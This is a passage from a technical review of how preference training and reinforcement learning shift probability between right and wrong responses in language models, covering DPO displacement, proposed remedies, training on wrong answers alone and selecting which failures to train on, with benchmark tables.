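|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes", and "No" after a space |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah", and other forms of "no" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never", and other forms of "sure" |

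Razin and colleagues call the displacement of probability benign when it leaves the answer unchanged, as in a move from "Yes" to "yes", and catastrophic when it reverses the answer, as when training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" makes it say "Yes".

None of these drops could have happened if each token had a separate score. The scores are linked because the model computes each one as the dot product of a hidden vector, which represents the text so far, and a fixed-length vector for the token. If training changed only the token vectors, each token would behave as if it had its own score. But training also moves the hidden vector in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector, so whatever the two vectors have in common cancels out.

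In a made-up example with two dimensions, let the first number stand for disagreement and the second for emphasis, with "No" at (1, 0), "Never" at (1, 1) and "Yes" at (−1, −0.5). "No" minus "Never" is (0, −1). Adding this difference to the hidden vector lowers the score of "Never" by 1, leaves "No" unchanged and raises "Yes" by 0.5. If the probabilities of "No", "Yes" and "Never" were 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, they become 0.82, 0.16 and 0.02. The loss has improved because "No" is now 46 times as likely as "Never", up from 17 times, but only "Yes" has become more probable.

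For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a measure of similarity, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let H_R be the sum of the hidden vectors at every position of the preferred response, and H_W the same sum for the rejected one. Then

CHES = H_R · H_W − ‖H_R‖²

This score has the same form as the gradient condition above, with the sign reversed, so a higher score predicts more displacement. To test this, the researchers sorted the pairs in a chat dataset by score, took groups of 512 from five points in the ranking and trained on each group separately. Preferred responses lost more probability in the groups with higher scores. The number of edits separating the two responses, which earlier work had suggested as a warning sign, did not predict the losses.

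On-policy samples do not prevent displacement. Razin and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two responses to each unsafe prompt, then used DPO to train it to prefer refusals. Its refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so training lowered the probability of one refusal in favour of a similar one, and probability moved to compliant responses.

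They remedied this by keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, which tended to contain one refusal and one non-refusal. DPO on these pairs raised the refusal rate. Adding a likelihood term for the preferred response, as Pang and colleagues did for mathematics, also prevented the drop, but raised refusals less. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well as keeping 5%, but refusal rates fell again when they kept more than 15%.

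Pairs built with a verifier always contain one right and one wrong response, so they avoid the worst case in the refusal data. The two responses can still be very similar, because a wrong solution often differs from a right one by a single mistake. Filtering by similarity might then remove the pairs that best isolate the error. Displacement may also do less harm in mathematics, where many responses lead to the right answer. In Pang and colleagues' experiment on GSM8K, plain DPO raised accuracy even though it made the right responses in the training pairs less likely. Some of the lost probability probably went to other right responses. Changes in pass@1 are therefore a better test of harm than the probability of one preferred response.

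### Remedies that change preference training

A direct way to limit the damage is to weaken the penalty. *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the rejected response's term in the DPO margin by a factor f between 0 and 1. The first step then gives the preferred response an extra gain over ordinary DPO, proportional to (1 − f) · g_R · g_W. For a fine-tuned Llama 3-8B, the overlap g_R · g_W was positive for 71% of pairs in a chat dataset. The drawback is a smaller separation between the two responses.

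With f = 0.95, the trained Llama model had a perplexity of 4.5 on preferred responses it had not trained on, compared with 19.0 after DPO. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. The effect on the quality of the model's own responses was much smaller. On MT-Bench, a set of chat questions with answers graded out of ten by GPT-4o, Llama scored 6.51 after DPO and 6.74 after the best version of DPO-Shift. For Qwen 2-7B, the scores were 6.88 and 7.04. Yang and colleagues tried 16 settings of f, and only seven of them beat DPO for Llama and three for Qwen, so the best scores are partly a result of selecting the best of many runs. At f = 0.5, both models did clearly worse than with DPO.

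Ren's remedy keeps the DPO loss and changes the fine-tuning before it. He trains the model on both the preferred and the rejected responses, so that the rejected ones are no longer improbable under the model when DPO begins. After four passes through the data with DPO, ChatGPT preferred this model's responses to those of the usual pipeline 69% of the time, and Claude 60% of the time. Before DPO, both judges slightly favoured the usual pipeline, as expected after training on worse responses. Models trained on their own recent mistakes need this step less, because they already give those mistakes a reasonable probability.

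Mouiche and Bahi apply the reduced penalty only where squeezing is likely. They multiply the rejected term by a gate that depends on the typical probability of the rejected response's tokens (their geometric mean). At their default settings the gate is close to 1 when that probability is 20%, 0.5 when it is 10%, and about 0.08 when it is 5%. They compared this method, Gate-DPO, with several alternatives on Pythia-410M and 5,000 chat pairs. IPO replaces DPO's loss with a squared one that aims for a fixed margin, and Cal-DPO adds a term that pulls the model's implicit rewards towards fixed targets. The changes in log-probability were:

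| Method | Preferred responses | Unrelated responses | Gap between preferred and rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −11.90 | −27.55 | +14.45 |
| Ren's extra fine-tuning, then DPO | −12.20 | −20.27 | +8.86 |
| DPO-Shift | −10.60 | −25.07 | +14.81 |
| IPO | −0.95 | −7.82 | +8.48 |
| Cal-DPO | +1.03 | −3.02 | +7.77 |
| Gate-DPO | +1.17 | −1.42 | +8.48 |

Methods that limit how far a pair can separate did much better here than DPO-Shift or Ren's extra fine-tuning. Gate-DPO's lead over Cal-DPO on preferred responses is small. How much DPO lowers the preferred responses depends on the model, and on the same dataset the drop was 6.24 for Qwen1.5-7B but only 0.06 for LLaMA-7B. The evidence that the gate improves the responses themselves is weak. Two GPT models preferred the gated versions 52% to 69% of the time, but on only 30 prompts. All of these comparisons used chat data, so the methods' effect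 on pass@1 in mathematics is unknown.

### Remedies that change reinforcement learning

Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy on mathematics in *SPS* ("Steering Probability Squeezing"). They alternated GRPO with short periods of training the model to imitate a selection of its own samples, including wrong ones. The selection favoured samples to which the model assigned low probability. As in Ren's method, the aim was to keep unlikely responses from becoming even less likely.

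They trained Qwen2.5-Math models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on 3,000, 5,000 or 10,000 problems and tested them on five competitions, which gives 15 comparisons with GRPO for each model. For the smaller model, SPS had a higher pass@128 in ten and tied in five. Its largest gain was from 33.3% to 53.3%, on AIME 2025 after training on 5,000 problems. For the larger model, SPS was higher in six, lower in six and tied in three. On AIME 2024, also after training on 5,000 problems, its pass@128 fell from 73.3% to 63.3%. Each competition has 30 problems, so one problem changes the score by 3.3 percentage points, and some of these differences are probably noise.

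The gains did not carry over to single attempts. After training on 3,000 problems, the smaller model averaged 3.0% pass@1 with SPS and 3.1% with GRPO. After training on 5,000 problems, the larger model averaged 5.6% with SPS and 8.7% with GRPO. SPS may help a model keep rare solutions available, but these results don't suggest that it would close the gap by raising pass@1.

Peng and colleagues got more consistent results by changing how GRPO treats individual tokens. Their method, CaSP (Candidate-aware Support Preservation), strengthens the penalty on a token in a wrong response only if it was the model's most likely choice at that position. In right responses, it shares a little of the reward with the other most likely tokens. Both changes apply only where the model was relatively uncertain about the next token. Averaged over six mathematics tests, the results were:

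| Model | Measure | Untrained | GRPO | CaSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | pass@1 | 25.8% | 41.7% | 43.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | pass@256 | 76.4% | 76.1% | 80.5% |
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | pass@1 | 14.2% | 23.3% | 24.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | pass@256 | 68.9% | 69.5% | 70.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | pass@1 | 29.4% | 46.5% | 49.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | pass@128 | 75.9% | 71.6% | 76.5% |

CaSP beat GRPO on both measures for all three models, though only slightly for Llama. Because CaSP changes the rewards as well as the penalties, these results do not show how much of the gain came from avoiding the squeezing effect. Applying the changes to every token of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses, instead of only the uncertain ones, lowered pass@1 by 9.3 points. CaSP also shares rewards only among the few most likely tokens, so it cannot directly recover a solution that depends on a token the model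 ranks lower.

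## Training on wrong answers alone

Preference training and GRPO use right and wrong responses together, so their results don't show how much a model learns from the wrong ones. Other experiments train only on wrong responses. Some penalise these responses, which makes them less likely, while others fine-tune the model on them as if they were reference solutions, which makes them more likely. Both approaches have raised accuracy, but for different reasons.

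### Penalties without rewards

Zhu and colleagues gave each right response a reward of +1 and each wrong one −1, then trained one copy of a model on the right responses only and another on the wrong ones only. The main model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B. It trained on 7,500 MATH problems, with eight samples per problem at temperature 1, and it drew new samples for every batch. The results on the MATH test set, from 256 samples per problem at temperature 0.6, were:

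| Training | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass@64 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 88.4% | 95.2% | 96.9% |
| Rewards only | 74.1% | 84.1% | 89.3% | 91.2% |
| Penalties only | 75.7% | 90.1% | 95.3% | 96.9% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 88.4% | 93.6% | 95.5% |
| Penalties plus rewards at one-tenth weight | 76.6% | 90.2% | 95.3% | 96.7% |

Training only with penalties for wrong answers raised pass@1 by 12.5 points, compared with 13.1 for GRPO, and left pass@256 unchanged. Training only with rewards for correct answers also raised pass@1, but pass@k fell below the untrained model's from k = 4 onwards.

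Zhu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B with its "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length before answering, switched off. As with the password-locked models, the ability was known to exist, because the model scores 94.5% on MATH with thinking on. With thinking off, training with penalties alone raised pass@1 to 94.0% and GRPO raised it to 93.9%, while training with rewards alone did not improve it.

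### Why penalties preserve variety

Zhu and colleagues give three reasons, based on the softmax gradient. First, penalties barely affect tokens with a probability near 1. Their analysis penalises a token's probability π rather than its logarithm, so the token's score falls in proportion to π(1 − π). This is 0.25 for a token at 50% and about 0.01 for one at 99%. Training therefore mostly preserves the grammar and routine steps in a wrong solution.

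Second, the most likely alternatives gain the most probability, so what replaces the mistake depends on the model's existing ranking. Third, once all eight samples for a problem are right, there is nothing to penalize and the problem has no further effect, whereas training on rewards alone keeps making the same solutions more likely. Such problems have no effect in GRPO either, so the third reason explains the advantage over rewards alone better than any advantage over GRPO.

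These reasons concern individual updates. If training could average over every possible response, rewards alone and penalties alone would change the model in the same way. Rewards alone maximise the probability of a right response, and penalties alone minimise the probability of a wrong one. The two probabilities sum to one, so the objectives have identical gradients.

The difference must therefore come from practical details, mainly from estimating the gradient with a few samples. A rewarded solution becomes more likely, so the model samples it more often and is rewarded for it again, while equally good solutions it didn't happen to sample lose probability. Penalties work against this feedback loop, because a penalised response becomes less likely to be sampled again.

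Measurements of entropy fit this account. Entropy is higher when a model spreads its probability over more tokens. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, it stayed close to its level before training under penalties alone and dropped quickly under rewards alone. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found the same contrast between training only on tokens with non-positive scores and training only on tokens with non-negative scores. *EAPO* (2026) also found it with Qwen3-8B on open-ended questions, where penalties made responses longer as well.

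Zhu and colleagues' weighted variant, in the last row of the table, keeps the full penalties and multiplies the rewards by 0.1. It matched or beat GRPO at every k on MATH. On AIME 2025 it reached 56.7% at k = 256, compared with 50.0% for GRPO, a difference of only two problems out of 30.

### Where penalties alone fail

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, repeated the comparison on logic puzzles as well as mathematics. They used DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and dropped either the right or the wrong responses from its updates. SynLogic is a set of synthetic puzzles that both models almost always fail at first:

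| Model and test | Untrained | Penalties only | Rewards only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 40.8% | 68.7% | 70.3% | 71.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH500 | 32.5% | 36.9% | 35.7% | 38.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SynLogic | 1.5% | 1.5% | 24.8% | 42.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, SynLogic | 0.8% | 0.0% | 13.0% | 21.0% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that penalties alone work only where the model's pass@k is already high. This is at least partly because of how DAPO scores responses. Like GRPO, it gives a wrong response a score of about −p and a right one about 1 − p, before scaling, where p is the probability that the model solves the problem. Penalties then contribute a fraction p of the average update and rewards contribute the rest, so penalties account for half the update at p = 0.5 but only 1.5% at p = 0.015.

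Zhu and colleagues' fixed penalty of −1 doesn't shrink in this way, but when success is rare, nearly every sample gets the penalty. The updates from different wrong responses then largely cancel out, leaving a small useful signal in a lot of noise. A reward for one rare right response is much more informative than these penalties.

In Wu and colleagues' results, penalizing wrong answers alone raised Llama's mathematics score by 4.4 points, compared with 6.1 for full training, although they count this among the cases where penalties fail. The clear failures are on tasks the model almost never solves.

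Much of Qwen's 27.9-point gain on MATH500 from penalties may have little to do with learning which answers were wrong, because Qwen2.5-7B also rose from 40.8% to 57.5% when Wu and colleagues assigned rewards at random. The same doubt applies to Zhu and colleagues' results, which also come from Qwen models on mathematics. Llama fell to 26.8% with random rewards, so its smaller gain from penalties is better evidence that the model learned from its mistakes.

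Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested three models and concluded that Zhu and colleagues' finding holds only for some:

- Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved with penalties alone, but less than with DAPO, and its pass@32 was about the same as DAPO's.
- DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had already learned long reasoning from a stronger model, got worse with penalties alone and with rewards alone. It improved steadily only with both.
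- Qwen3-8B-Base made no steady progress with penalties alone and eventually produced garbled characters. With rewards alone, it learned to guess answers without reasoning.

The same mechanism that preserves variety can also produce garbled text. Penalties keep moving probability away from likely tokens, and without rewards nothing draws the model back towards coherent text. *Negative Advantages Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) describes a similar collapse in search agents, which are models that look up information over several turns. Penalties outweighed rewards for almost all of training, and well-written responses with wrong final answers kept losing probability until the model's language broke down.

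Tang and colleagues also counted the short word sequences in each response that had not appeared earlier in training. Training with penalties alone produced the most new sequences, and training with rewards alone produced the fewest. They interpret new sequences as discovery of new reasoning, but garbled text also contains them, so a high count doesn't show that the new text is useful. When they varied the weights of rewards and penalties on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, they got the best validation results with rewards weighted half as much as penalties. Relative to penalties, that is five times the weight Zhu and colleagues gave rewards, though the two groups used different algorithms.

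### Using wrong answers as a contrast

In *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, Hamdan and Yuret (2025) fine-tuned one copy of a model on questions paired with right answers and another on questions paired with wrong ones, without penalising the wrong answers during training. Their method, Likra, answers a multiple-choice question by taking each option's log-probability under the first copy, subtracting its log-probability under the second, and picking the option with the highest result. An option therefore scores badly if the second copy gives it an especially high probability.

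The wrong answers came from the tests' own options, not from the model. The accuracies were:

| Model and test | Untrained | Right answers only | Likra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, ARC-Challenge | 60.0% | 66.3% | 81.2% |
| Mistral-7B, HellaSwag | 83.2% | 84.7% | 96.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, ARC-Challenge | 52.2% | 54.9% | 73.2% |

On ARC, most of the gain came between 64 and 256 wrong examples. Going from 64 to 128 took eight training updates and added nearly 15 points, while each doubling of the right examples added less than one point on average. The jump remained when the untrained model replaced the copy trained on right answers, so the method needed no right answers.

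Hamdan and Yuret argue that a few hundred wrong answers can't teach a model the facts needed for other questions, so the model must have known those facts already, but the probability it gave to plausible alternatives obscured that knowledge. Their measurements on test questions offer some support. The copy trained on wrong answers gave wrong options more probability and right ones less, although its fine-tuning data contained no right answers.

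But the copy may also have learned what wrong options look like. A language model wrote the wrong endings in HellaSwag, so a detector of machine-written text would do well there without knowing more about the subject. Wrong options written by examiners may have recognisable patterns too. When Hamdan and Yuret paired ARC questions with unrelated answers from HellaSwag, accuracy still rose to 70%, perhaps because subtracting the second score corrects for phrases that are likely in any context. The remaining 11 points depended on plausible wrong answers to the same question, and either knowledge or the style of the options could explain them.

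Likra also only chooses from a list, so its results are evidence about whether a model can recognise right answers, not whether it can produce them. The same is true of the probe that ranked facts a model almost never stated.

The benefit of near misses carries over to generated solutions. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) trained a separate model to write coherent solutions with wrong final answers, then used them as negative examples for three other models. On seven benchmarks, these examples worked better than every alternative tested. Models trained on less carefully chosen negative examples often did worse than models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. The useful solutions mostly contained subtle errors of knowledge rather than obvious breaks in logic.

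### Imitating a stronger model's wrong solutions

Fine-tuning on wrong solutions should teach a model to make mistakes. Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Unearthing Gems from Stones*, found a large improvement instead. They took solutions from an open dataset generated by DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, and built two training sets on the same problems. One contained 19,000 solutions with right answers and the other 19,000 with wrong answers. The results for Qwen2.5-14B were:

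| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 13.3% |
| Solutions with wrong answers | 41.7% | 34.0% |
| Solutions with right answers | 52.8% | 39.4% |

Training on the wrong solutions produced about three-quarters as much gain as training on the right ones. The exact size of both gains is uncertain because, according to the text, training started from the base version of Qwen2.5-14B, but the table compares the results with the instruction-tuned version.

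Yang and colleagues attribute the result to what the wrong solutions contain. Besides correct steps, a long solution with a wrong answer often includes checks of earlier work and switches to a new approach. In their data, these checks and switches were more frequent in wrong solutions than in right ones, partly because the wrong ones were longer. The student model learned to check its work and change approach, but it also learned the errors.

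The solutions in these experiments came from a stronger model, so none of this is self-improvement. Yang and colleagues next showed how much the source can matter. They sampled 32 solutions to each of 2,069 problems from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which had already learned from R1, and fine-tuned it on its own correct solutions. Its AIME 2024 score fell by 7.5 points, whereas a different model had improved after training on a stronger model's wrong solutions.

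Yang and colleagues refined the penalties to account for useful steps in wrong solutions. They had two other models judge each step, and if both accepted it, training penalised it less or even rewarded it. They report that this did better than DPO and an offline version of GRPO on the same data.

### Imitating the model's own samples

Fine-tuning a model on its own unfiltered samples, drawn at temperature 1, has no effect on average, because the samples already follow the model's distribution. Training on only the right samples or only the wrong ones makes that kind of answer more likely.

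*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tested something close to training on wrong answers alone. It replaced the training labels with the model's own wrong answers and rewarded responses that matched them. The model learned these answers more easily than correct ones because it already gave them a high probability. Its accuracy fell, and its entropy was 9% lower on average than with correct labels.

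Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, fine-tuned a model on its own solutions to about 10,000 programming problems without running or checking them. They sampled one solution per problem and discarded only empty or one-line responses. On LiveCodeBench v6, a set of recent programming problems, Qwen3-30B-Instruct rose from 42.4% to 55.3% pass@1 and from 53.5% to 71.6% pass@5. All six models tested improved in pass@1, by 2.1 to 12.9 points.

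Training on ordinary samples would have changed nothing on average, so the gain must come from how the researchers drew their samples. They used a temperature of 1.6 for this model. At every position, they kept only the 20 most likely tokens, then narrowed those to the smallest group with a combined probability of at least 80%.

Zhang and colleagues explain the effect by distinguishing two kinds of position in a program. At a "lock", only one token is right, such as the name of a variable already in use, but many wrong tokens each have a small probability. At a "fork", several tokens are reasonable because they begin different solutions. At a low temperature, the model rarely picks a wrong token at a lock, but it takes the same branch at nearly every fork. Raising the temperature makes it try more branches but also causes more errors at locks.

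Training on the altered samples affects locks and forks differently. At a lock, one or two tokens remain after truncation, so the model learns to put nearly all its probability on them. At a fork, several remain, and the high temperature makes their probabilities more even. The trained model can therefore explore different solutions with less risk of a mistake.

The researchers illustrate this with a small artificial task with one fork and three locks on each successful path. Training raises the probability of the right token at a lock from 75% to 94.8%. At temperature 1, with no tokens removed, the chance of passing all three locks rises from 42% to 85%. The fork and the starting point still cause many failures, but the best success rate at any temperature rises from 8.3% to 13.8%.

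Adjusting the untrained model's sampling settings didn't achieve the same result. Its pass@1 on LiveCodeBench stayed between 41.3% and 43.5% across the temperatures tested. Temperature and cut-offs apply one rule to every position and keep the model's ranking of tokens, whereas training can change each position differently.

In their most surprising test, Zhang and colleagues sampled the training data at a temperature of 2.0 without removing any tokens. About 62% of the responses contained no code that could be extracted, and others turned into a mixture of languages halfway through. As long as the sampler removed unlikely tokens during testing, training on these responses still raised pass@1 to 48.1%, a gain that can't have come from copying correct programs.

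The result suggests that the model misallocates probability in a way that isn't visible in the answer distribution. The model may choose a sound approach and then fail because small probabilities of a wrong token add up over hundreds of positions. Correcting this requires no labels, because the right token at a lock is usually already the most likely one. But the method has no information about which branch of a fork is right, so it doesn't directly help when the model prefers a wrong approach.

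The headline gain is probably somewhat inflated. This version of LiveCodeBench v6 has only 131 problems, and Zhang and colleagues explored training and sampling settings on those same problems. On 374 older problems, the same model gained 8.5 points. Smaller models also lost some other abilities. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-4B-Instruct fell from 61.3% to 55.0%, and Llama-3.1-8B fell from 4.7% to 0.3%, often because it answered mathematics problems with a block of code.

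Other groups have had less success with unchecked samples. Lee and Liang (2026), in *Self-Verified Distillation*, found that training Qwen3-4B on its own unfiltered programs made it worse on two versions of LiveCodeBench. Training it only on solutions that passed all of the model's own checks raised its scores by up to 4.2 and 6.7 points over the untrained model.

Different sampling settings may explain the conflicting results. Lee and Liang used a temperature of 0.8, which sharpens forks as well as locks, whereas Zhang and colleagues used 1.6 for their similar 4-billion-parameter model. However, Zhang and colleagues also used 0.8 for Llama-3.1-8B, with a stricter cut-off, and that model gained 3.5 points.

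Hao, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Policy Distillation via Capability-Selective Subspace Projection*, adapted the method to mathematics and general questions as well as code, with mixed results. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on GSM8K fell from 49% to 28%. But the starting score was already very low for that model on grade-school math, so problems with the prompt or answer extraction may explain part of the fall.

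## Which failures are worth training on

When a model is fine-tuned on its own correct responses, much of the training can go to problems it already solves. Liu, Qian and Chen (2026), in *Learning from the Gap Between Pass@K and Pass@1*, tested whether a model learns more from problems it gets wrong on its single answer but solves within a few samples. Their method, GapFT, uses wrong answers only to select problems, then trains the model on a correct response to each one.

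### Sorting the problems

Liu and colleagues took one greedy answer and eight samples per problem from the untrained model, which gives three groups:

- solved problems, where the greedy answer is right
- reachable failures, where the greedy answer is wrong but at least one sample is right
- missed failures, where the greedy answer and all eight samples are wrong

GapFT keeps the shortest correct response to each reachable failure and trains on it with ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The main experiments tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on LogiQA 2.0 and ReClor, two sets of multiple-choice logic questions. The training responses were only option letters, so the models learned which option to choose rather than how to reason towards it.

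With only four options per question, many failures may be reachable only through lucky guesses. This probably does less harm here than in mathematics, because a correctly guessed letter is still the right label and comes with no faulty reasoning for the model to learn.

Two comparison runs used the same number of problems and updates as GapFT. One drew its problems at random from the whole pool of solved problems and reachable failures, and the other used only solved problems. A larger run used the whole pool, which had three to 47 times as many problems. Pass@1 is the accuracy of greedy answers to separate test questions:

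| Model and test | Untrained | Solved only | Random draw | GapFT | Whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, LogiQA | 50.3% | 55.8% | 60.3% | 62.6% | 65.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ReClor | 55.4% | 61.3% | 69.1% | 70.7% | 73.8% |
| Mistral-7B, LogiQA | 47.3% | 49.7% | 49.6% | 51.9% | 53.2% |
| Mistral-7B, ReClor | 48.8% | 53.5% | 52.5% | 54.3% | 57.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LogiQA | 68.5% | 68.5% | 68.2% | 68.8% | 70.1% |
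| Qwen2.5-7B, ReClor | 72.2% | 72.0% | 71.5% | 72.5% | 73.2% |

GapFT clearly improved Llama and Mistral. On LogiQA, Llama gained 12.3 points (95% interval 10.4 to 14.2). GapFT's advantage over the random draw is much less certain. It scored higher in all six comparisons, by 0.6 to 2.3 points, but with three training runs each, only the interval for Mistral on LogiQA excludes zero. The average lead is 1.6 points (95% interval 0.8 to 2.5), though Liu and colleagues added this average after the fact.

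Training Llama only on LogiQA problems it already solved added 5.5 points, almost half of GapFT's gain, so some of that gain had nothing to do with failures. Better formatting explains little of the 5.5-point increase, because a more lenient answer check raised the untrained model's score by only 0.4 points.

### Corrections minus regressions

Let p_S, p_R and p_M be the shares of test problems that are solved, reachable failures and missed failures before training. After training, let c_R and c_M be the fractions of the two kinds of failure that the model now gets right, and let d be the fraction of solved problems that it now gets wrong. Then

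change in pass@1 = p_R · c_R + p_M · c_M − p_S · d

The identity is exact because every problem belongs to one group. For Llama on LogiQA, GapFT gave:

| Group before training | Share of test problems | Fraction that changed | Effect on pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachable failures | 26.6% | 54.7% corrected | +14.6 points |
| Missed failures | 23.1% | 31.0% corrected | +7.2 points |
| Solved problems | 50.3% | 18.8% lost | −9.5 points |

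Llama therefore lost almost one in five of the answers it previously got right. Training on the random draw corrected fewer failures but lost only 12.5% of the solved problems, and training on the whole pool lost 11.0%. Training on the whole pool corrected about as many reachable failures as GapFT, so it scored higher mainly because Llama kept more right answers.

The identity also explains why Qwen's accuracy barely changed. On LogiQA, its greedy accuracy was 68.5% and its pass@8 was 70.7%. Only about 2% of its test problems were therefore reachable failures, and correcting all of them would have added about two points. Llama's pass@8 was 76.8%, and GapFT closed a little under half of the gap between Llama's greedy accuracy and that figure.

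Which group a failure falls into depends partly on chance. When Liu and colleagues redrew the eight samples four times, 36% of Llama's failures on LogiQA and 44% on ReClor moved between groups. Repeating one training run with identical data and settings changed LogiQA accuracy by only 0.07 points, but it changed whether the answer was right on 331 of the 1,367 problems. Some of the corrections and regressions are therefore random and cancel out in the overall accuracy.

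Training might also correct failures just by changing how often the model picks each answer letter. To test this, Liu and colleagues shuffled the trained model's answers among test problems that were in the same group and had received the same answer before training. This preserves the letter frequencies but breaks the link between answers and problems. In an earlier Llama run on LogiQA, the real answers corrected 50.7% of reachable failures and the shuffled ones 21.9%. On ReClor, the figures were 55.6% and 23.9%. Letter frequencies could therefore account for some of the corrections, but not most.

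### How far to search

The first few samples find most of the useful failures. In one Llama experiment, Liu and colleagues kept only the failed problems that the first sample solved, about a quarter of GapFT's problems, and replaced the rest with solved problems. Compared with training on solved problems alone, this added 5.5 points on LogiQA and 5.7 on ReClor, while full GapFT added 6.8 and 9.4. Every version used the same number of problems and updates, so extra training can't explain the gains.

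A second experiment tested the failures that the model first solved in samples five to eight, which were again about a quarter of the problems. Training on them instead of solved problems changed pass@1 by −0.2 points on LogiQA (interval −1.8 to +1.5) and +0.2 on ReClor (−3.5 to +3.9). The model corrected more failures but lost more of its earlier right answers. The ReClor interval is wide enough that it includes both a useful gain and a real loss.

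*Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar limit for preference training on mathematics. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained with DPO on pairs from 2, 4, 8 or 16 samples per problem. The number of pairs rose from 5,246 to 16,241, but average accuracy on five tests fell slightly, from 21.7% with 2 samples to 21.1%, 20.6% and 20.7% with 4, 8 and 16. Before DPO, the model scored 17.9%.

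Lucky guesses are one likely reason. Human experts checked responses that the verifier had accepted. On problems where two attempts were enough to get both a right and a wrong answer, 28% of those responses were false positives. The share was 35% on problems that took three or four attempts and 49% on problems that took five to eight.

Rare right answers also require a larger change to the model, even when the reasoning is sound. Suppose training raises the probability of solving a problem from 1/N to η. Rao and colleagues use KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and show that the new distribution must differ from the old one by at least about

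η · log N − H(η), where H(η) = −η log η − (1 − η) log(1 − η)

For η = 0.9, the exact minimum is 0.37 when N = 2 and 2.18 when N = 16. The second problem therefore requires a shift about six times as large, which makes side effects on other problems more likely.

### Failures that the model's samples miss

Someone with an answer key could train on any failure without searching for right responses. Liu and colleagues tested this by replacing GapFT's problems with the same number of failures chosen using the reference answers (often called gold labels). About half of these were missed failures. The training responses were still single letters, and the number of updates stayed the same.

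Llama scored 9.5 points lower than with GapFT on LogiQA (interval 7.7 to 11.3) and 6.9 points lower on ReClor (1.4 to 12.2). It corrected more of the missed failures, but on LogiQA the additional regressions alone lowered its score by 11.3 points, which means it lost about 41% of the problems it had previously solved. Under this training recipe, then, failures with correct labels are not all equally useful.

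Liu and colleagues suggest that training on missed failures moves the model too far from its existing behaviour. If a model gives a wrong letter a probability of 97% and the right letter 1%, training must raise the right letter's score by 4.6 relative to the wrong one to make them equally likely. If the probabilities are 45% and 35%, an increase of 0.25 is enough. The model uses the same parameters across problems, so the larger change is more likely to disturb other answers. Hard failures may also include more problems whose reference answers are wrong.

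*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (Diao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides separate support for the first explanation. The researchers left out of the fine-tuning loss the tokens that a model considered unlikely while it was confident about a different token, and the usual decline on general tests almost disappeared. They then developed a softer method that gives each token less weight the more certain the model is about what should come next.

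With ordinary fine-tuning on mathematics, Qwen3-4B-Instruct's average on general tests fell from 81.1% to 76.5%. With the new weighting it fell only to 80.1%, and the mathematics scores were almost the same. The training solutions came from a much larger model, so this is evidence about unlikely tokens in general rather than missed failures.

Missed failures do much less harm when the training data also includes solved problems. Liu and colleagues added 2,133 solved ReClor problems to both training sets. Accuracy rose from 63.7% to 71.9% with the failures chosen by reference answer and from 70.6% to 72.4% with GapFT, leaving no clear difference between the two methods. Most of the recovered accuracy came from fewer regressions. The test had only two runs per condition and also increased the number of updates, so the solved problems may not account for all of the gain. In an earlier set of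 runs that included solved problems, training on the failures chosen by reference answer gave ReClor accuracy 5.3 points higher than training on GapFT's.

The age of the samples may matter too. GapFT samples once from the model before training and repeats each response eight times. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found that training on data from the initial model alone was not enough to prevent forgetting, but drawing new samples at every epoch (one pass through the training data) reduced it substantially. New samples would also show which problems the model had started to get wrong.

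Reinforcement learning with GRPO already gets no training signal from a problem when every sample is wrong. This may be why training on the hardest tenth of the problems could produce the largest gains in *Hard Examples Are All You Need* (Pikus, Tiwari and Ye, 2025).

### More problems or more repetition

Liu and colleagues also tested GapFT on MATH, where the training responses contain full solutions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 188 reachable failures, four times each. Its pass@1 on 600 other problems rose from 62.8% to 66.1%, while training on a random draw of the same size raised it to 64.1%. The interval for the two-point difference includes zero.

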